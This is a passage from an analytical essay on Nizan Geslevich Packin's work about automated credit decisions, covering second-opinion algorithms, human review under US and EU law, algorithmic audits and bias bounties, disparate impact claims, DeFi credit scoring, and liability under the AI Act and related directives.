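The idea of using a different algorithm as a checker has the advantage that the second algorithm need not see the first one's answer. Geslevich Packin gives the example of Amazon, which discovered that its recruiting software discriminated against women only after testing it with other software. The obvious problem is that similar models may make the same mistakes. Suppose that two credit models each misjudge a share *e* of applicants, and that the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. If the first model misjudges someone, the chance that the second does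 too is

*e* + *ρ*(1 − *e*).

If both models have an error rate of 10% and their errors are independent, the second would miss only 10% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it would miss 55%. Some correlation is likely in lending, because lenders buy data from the same few credit bureaus, and a false record of a missed payment will mislead any model that uses it.

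Packin's condition that the second algorithm use different data and assumptions would reduce this problem, but even similar models sometimes disagree. In the Korean experiment, two OpenAI models received the same table of products, and one produced a much riskier portfolio than the other. Savers can learn from such disagreement that there is more than one reasonable answer, but not which one to choose.

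### Keeping human service affordable

In *Paywalling humans*, Packin (2025) argues that companies particularly hurt disadvantaged, elderly and disabled customers when they automate customer service and make access to a person a premium product. She wants technology to support human service rather than replace it, and calls for clear regulation of what it costs to reach a person. She also discusses how the Federal Trade Commission and the CFPB could enforce consumer protection law against these practices. Levesque (2024) makes a related complaint about AI more generally, that elites have "the luxury of dealing with humans instead of machines".

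Access to a person can be worth protecting even if, as Packin suspects, human reviewers mostly defer to the computer. An employee who is bad at second-guessing a credit score can still explain a letter, help someone who cannot use the app, or notice that the file belongs to a different person with the same name. Packin's support for this access conflicts with her doubts about reviewers only if a firm offers a friendly employee as its safeguard against bad decisions. That is a real risk, because Yang and colleagues concluded that a banker's involvement made advice more persuasive mainly through emotional trust, not because customers thought the advice was better. Cheap access to a person could then make people less likely to look elsewhere.

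### Human review in US and EU law

US credit law gives applicants no general right to have a person review an automated decision. They can dispute errors in a credit bureau's file, which the bureau must then investigate, but this does not help someone whose data is correct but whose score is unreasonable. The CFPB's two withdrawn circulars dealt with the reasons for a decision, not its review.

The EU's Court of Justice addressed lenders' deference to credit scores in the SCHUFA case, C-634/21. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that lenders almost always refused loans when the score was insufficient, so the Court of Justice treated the score itself as the decision. It reasoned that otherwise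 there would be a gap in protection, because the lender usually could not explain the score and the bureau would not have to.

The ruling reflects Packin's worry, since it looks at whether people actually depart from the score rather than at who formally decides. But it relies on human intervention, the remedy she doubts. Lenders whose employees often change the result, as LendingClub's did, could also avoid the ruling by arguing that they do not draw strongly on the score.

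The EU's new credit directive closes most of that gap for loans, because its rights apply even if a person made the final decision. The consumer can ask for an explanation, give their point of view, and ask the lender to review the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses credit after automated processing must tell the applicant about the right to a human assessment. However, the lender reviews its own decision, and the directive does not require the reviewer to be independent or to look at the file before seeing the score.

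Article 14 of the AI Act comes closest to Packin's diagnosis because it mentions automation bias by name. Providers must design high-risk systems so that overseers can stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output, and can disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties address Egelman's problem better than Packin's, since knowing about a bias does not remove it. For some biometric identification systems, Article 14 also generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. This provides a second opinion, but the requirement does not cover credit scoring. The other duties do, but they will not apply to it until December 2027.

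### A second lender

For the applicant with the 18% offer, the simplest second opinion is another lender's offer. At 12%, the monthly payment would fall from about $362 to $332, saving the applicant about $1,058 over the term. A second opinion on a loan is easier to use than one on investments, because the applicant can take the cheaper loan without working out which model is right. The second lender also has a reason to look for customers the first has overcharged, unlike a reviewer at the first lender.

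Formal applications to other lenders can leave inquiries on a credit file and lower the score slightly, although many lenders will quote a rate without a formal application. The bigger limitation is that a second lender using the same contact data may well quote 18% too. This is most likely to affect people with thin credit files, because every lender finds the same gaps in their records and may turn to the same alternative data to fill them. A review by the first lender may be the only second opinion they can get.

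## Audits, liability and oversight

Geslevich Packin wants outsiders to conduct algorithmic audits, which examine a system for errors or discrimination. A second lender's offer can save one applicant $1,058, but the first lender still uses its model to price everyone else's loans. Testing the model on many applicants is necessary to find out whether it systematically overcharges people.

It is unclear how strongly Packin supports mandatory audits. The abstract of the 2020 article refers to "requiring algorithmic auditing", but in the introduction she writes only that it "might make sense to consider mandating" audits. In the audits she describes, outside examiners study how a firm built its system without revealing its trade secrets. She also suggests crowdsourcing this work by rewarding people who work out what an algorithm is doing, similar to the "bug bounty" programs through which companies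 such as Apple, Microsoft and PayPal already pay hackers for reporting security flaws.

### Testing a model from outside

An audit can be useful even if nobody can explain the model. The article cites Cathy O'Neil, a mathematician who writes about harmful algorithms, who advises auditors to start by treating the system as a black box that takes in data and produces conclusions. For the invented loan, an auditor could submit the same application twice, changing only the online contacts. If the rate moves from 12% to 18%, the contacts caused the difference for that application. The auditor still would not know why the contacts raised the rate, and checking whether the increase reflects real risk would take repayment records, which only the lender has.

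Rare faults require many tests. If a model mistreats a share *q* of applicants, and testers recognize the fault whenever they see it, the chance that *n* random tests find at least one case is

1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If a fault affects 1% of applicants, 100 tests have about a 63% chance of finding at least one case, and 300 tests have about a 95% chance. This is a decent argument for using a crowd to run the tests.

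Bounties work less well for discrimination than for security. A hacker can prove a security flaw with one successful attack, but discrimination is usually a pattern across thousands of decisions, and a single tester sees only a few of them. Twitter ran an early bias bounty in 2021 on the software that cropped users' photos. The winner showed that the software favored slim, young and light-skinned faces. Entrants could run it as often as they liked because Twitter had published the code, which a lender would be unlikely to do.

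In a footnote, Geslevich Packin cites the scholars Deven Desai and Joshua Kroll, who warn that audits may create "the illusion of clarity" where clarity is impossible. She does not return to this warning when she proposes audits. The problem matters most for models that keep changing, since an audit of the version a lender used in March may not apply to the one it uses in June.

Her proposal also relies heavily on the firm's goodwill. She acknowledges that audits have no standard protocol, and she does not say who would choose the auditor, what data the firm must hand over, whether the results become public or what happens if the system fails. Firms that volunteer for audits mostly do so because they expect regulators to require them eventually, and those with the most to hide have little reason to volunteer.

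Even a legal duty can fail if it leaves firms too much discretion. Since 2023, New York City has required independent bias audits of some automated hiring tools, but employers largely decide for themselves whether their tool is covered. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit.

### Proving disparate impact

Suppose an audit of the lender does find a pattern. Of 1,000 white applicants, 60% got the 12% rate, and of 1,000 Black applicants, 45% did. The gap is nearly seven times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. (Even this step is harder than it sounds, because US lenders generally may not ask about race outside mortgage lending. Analysts often have to estimate it from surnames and addresses.)

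A disparate impact claim requires more than a statistical gap. The 2020 article explains why plaintiffs would struggle, drawing on *Learning Algorithms and Discrimination*, a chapter in which Packin and Lev-Aretz examined how the law treats data-driven discrimination. The rules the article describes come mainly from employment and housing cases.

First, the plaintiff must identify a specific policy that caused the gap. Courts have said that a one-time decision may not count as a policy, and Geslevich Packin argues that a model that keeps learning may make almost only one-time decisions. This is her weakest point, because the Supreme Court made that remark in 2015 about a developer choosing where to put a building, which has little in common with running thousands of applications through the same software. The plaintiff could identify the use of contact data as the policy, and the lender would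 have trouble denying that it had a policy.

The plaintiff must then meet the Court's "robust causality requirement", which protects defendants from liability for disparities they did not create. Geslevich Packin expects firms to argue that their algorithms merely followed existing patterns of bias. Here the lender could say that Black applicants' friends have weaker credit records because of past discrimination by others. The plaintiff's best reply would be to run the model again without the contact data. If the gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to 3, the lender's choice of data accounts for most of it, even if past discrimination shaped that data.

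The lender would then raise the business necessity defense, arguing that it needs the contacts to tell safer applicants from riskier ones. This defense would probably succeed if the lender's own records showed that the contacts predicted repayment. It would be much weaker if the lender had bought the idea from a vendor and never tested it.

Finally, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less harmful method would have served the lender equally well. Dropping the contacts might not qualify, because the lender would have to charge both groups the same rate and could lose its safer customers to a rival. The plaintiff would do better to show that another source, such as bank records, separates the groups about as accurately with a smaller racial gap. But the plaintiff would have to build an alternative model to show this, and that requires the lender's data. Geslevich Packin is right that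 secrecy makes this step especially difficult.

Other scholars are more optimistic. Selmi (2022), whose earlier work on the history of the doctrine Geslevich Packin cites, argues that algorithms are likely to discriminate less than people, and that disparate impact law is adequate for judging them, even black-box ones. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, go further and argue that algorithms should make discrimination easier to prove, provided that the law regulates how firms design them and requires firms to keep detailed records.

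Kleinberg and colleagues have a point that a lending model, unlike a human loan officer, can be rerun with one fact removed. But a plaintiff can run this test only with access to the model and its data. The dispute is therefore less about algorithms than about what firms must keep and disclose, which a bounty program would not settle.

### The technology judgment rule

*Regtech, Compliance and Technology Judgement Rule* (Packin, 2018) contains no legal standard for firms that rely on software, although its title seems to suggest one. The phrase "technology judgment rule" appears again only as a section heading, and Packin never says what the rule would require or excuse. The name recalls the business judgment rule, under which US courts defer to company directors' honest and informed decisions, but the article sets out neither a similar protection for firms that trust their software nor a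 penalty for trusting it too much.

The article is about the limits of "RegTech", software that helps firms comply with regulation. Rising compliance costs gave banks a reason to want it. By one estimate, the six largest US banks spent $70.2 billion on compliance in 2013, about twice the 2007 figure. One section warns that such software can crowd out human judgment. It relies on the legal scholar Kenneth Bamberger, who argued that programmers interpret the law when they turn it into code, and may convert a broad principle into a rigid rule that even the firm's managers do not understand.

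Adverse action notices are a good example, though not one of Packin's. A programmer might implement the duty to give specific reasons by matching each result to the nearest of 20 stock phrases. The software would then produce a notice every time, but some would be wrong.

Packin also describes "anti-RegTech", technology that firms build to frustrate regulators, and notes that usually no law specifically forbids it. Packin ends the article by recommending more transparency, greater technical expertise among lawmakers, cooperation between lawmakers and firms, and recognition of human judgment. These are sensible aims, but a court could not use them to decide whether a lender was liable.

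### Credit scores on a blockchain

Finding someone to hold liable is harder still in decentralized finance, or DeFi, where programs called "smart contracts" replace the lender. These programs are stored on a blockchain, a transaction record shared among many computers, and run automatically. Savers put cryptocurrency into a common pool, and the program lends it out and collects the interest. Borrowers appear only as wallet addresses, so one who defaults can walk away.

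For this reason, most DeFi loans require collateral worth more than the loan. Someone might lock up $1,500 of cryptocurrency to borrow $1,000, under a contract that sells the collateral once the debt reaches 80% of the collateral's value. A price fall of about 17% would trigger the sale. Such loans are of little use to people without savings. Decentralized credit scoring is supposed to help them borrow with less collateral.

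*Crypto-Native Credit Score* (Packin and Lev-Aretz, 2024) examines credit scores that use only blockchain records. One company, Spectral, considered a wallet's age, past transactions and history of forced sales, among other factors. A borrower can game such a score by leaving a wallet with a poor record unlinked and applying with another.

In *Decentralized credit scoring*, Packin and Lev-Aretz discuss systems that combine blockchain data with outside information, from ordinary credit reports to social media. A smart contract cannot look up this outside information itself, so it depends on "oracles", services that supply it. An oracle that delivers a false record of a missed payment can make a score wrong even if the contract's code works correctly. Upgrades to the contract can also introduce errors.

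The two authors' most original concern is predatory lending. People without a blockchain record have to build one, usually by taking out the overcollateralized loans that the scores were meant to replace. To get these loans, they must buy volatile assets they may not be able to afford to lose. One platform, Telefy, promised higher scores to users who held its own coin, although holding it has no obvious connection to repaying debts.

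The mechanism is plausible, but the article has little evidence that it has hurt many borrowers. The article does show that crypto promoters targeted minority communities, which then suffered heavily in the 2022 crash. Much of that harm came from the failure of centralized crypto companies rather than from blockchain-based credit scores.

Existing law fits these systems badly. Packin and Lev-Aretz think that a service selling scores to others is probably a consumer reporting agency under the FCRA, while a platform that scores borrowers only for its own loans may not be. The FCRA protects individuals, and it is unclear whether a wallet's score counts as a score for its owner. ECOA applies to "persons", including companies and partnerships, but a program that nobody controls may be neither.

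The article notes that many supposedly decentralized projects are not very decentralized, and that the people who create or run them may be liable. In the *Ooki DAO* case, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a US financial regulator, argued that members of an online collective could be liable for its violations if they had voted on how to run it. The agency won by default in 2023 because nobody appeared to defend the collective. But the same year, a federal court dismissed a lawsuit that traders had brought against the developers and financial backers of the exchange Uniswap over fraudulent tokens.

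Packin and Lev-Aretz want the CFPB to lead oversight. It can write rules against unfair, deceptive or abusive practices, and its founding statute defines a "person" to include any "other entity", which they read as covering DeFi lending platforms. They also want it to regulate "finfluencers", people who promote financial products on social media. Before any promotion, finfluencers would have to tell regulators about their payments, ownership stakes, conflicts of interest, wallet addresses, education and criminal record. If they broke the rules, their earnings from the promotion would go into a fund for harmed consumers.

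A broad definition gives the CFPB authority over a platform but does not ensure that anyone can carry out the agency's orders. The companion article, *Decentralized credit scoring* (2024), makes the more practical proposal of strengthening regulation at the points where DeFi connects to traditional finance. For example, a regulator can locate and fine a credit bureau that sells data to an oracle. Either plan needs a willing regulator, though, and the CFPB has been cutting back its enforcement since 2025.

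The 2018 compliance article, the 2020 article and *Crypto-Native Credit Score* all identify gaps in the law, but none proposes a full liability standard for automated decisions. Such a standard would have to specify who owes a duty, how careful they must be, what the injured person must prove and which losses count. The compensation fund is the closest any of the three comes to a rule on who pays for harm, and it covers only promoters.

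### Who pays in the United States

For decades, Regulation B said that Congress intended ECOA to allow an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. In a rulemaking that began in November 2025 and continued into 2026, the CFPB took the opposite position and moved to delete the test. It mainly argues that ECOA lacks the language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Intentional discrimination would remain illegal, including the deliberate use of a neutral factor as a stand-in for race.

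The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and since 2024 courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A private plaintiff can therefore still argue that ECOA covers it, but without the CFPB's support, and the defendant can use the agency's reasoning. The plaintiff must now persuade the court to hear the claim before facing Packin's four obstacles.

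Some state law is more promising. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million to settle claims that its automated lending model had disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest denied wrongdoing but agreed to test its models for unfair results, which is close to the compulsory audit that the 2020 article only partly proposes.

A borrower who won under ECOA could recover the extra $1,058, legal costs and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. Borrowers who merely have friends with poor credit would still have no claim.

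### Who pays in the European Union

The AI Act works mainly through duties and fines. The provider of a credit-scoring system must manage risks, check its data, keep technical documentation, run a quality management system, register the system in an EU database, correct faults and report serious incidents. The provider also assesses for itself whether the system complies before putting it on the market, so the Act does not require the outside examiners that Packin wants. Regulators can later demand documents and training data and, under stricter conditions, source code.

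A breach of these duties can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For banned practices, such as unlawful social scoring, the limits are €35 million and 7%. For small firms, the lower of the two figures applies. Once the duties start to apply in December 2027, a lender with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €30 million over its scoring system, though the borrower would receive none of the money.

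In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate law to help victims, the AI Liability Directive. It would have let courts order firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. In some cases, courts would also have presumed that a firm's fault had caused the system's harmful output. These measures addressed two of the difficulties Packin describes, secrecy and causation. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement.

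The revised Product Liability Directive did become law and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. However, it covers only death, injury, property damage and data loss. According to its preamble, purely financial loss, discrimination and breaches of privacy do not by themselves lead to liability. An overpriced loan is a purely financial loss, so the borrower would not be compensated under the directive.

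That leaves claimants to rely on older laws. EU rules against indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, cover race and sex in services offered to the public. Once a claimant presents facts that suggest discrimination, the firm must prove there was none, which is more generous to claimants than the US approach. The GDPR also lets people claim compensation for financial loss caused by unlawful use of their data, and a firm avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible. A European borrower whose lender took contacts from a social network could use the GDPR without belonging to a protected group, but would have to show that the contacts had raised the interest rate.
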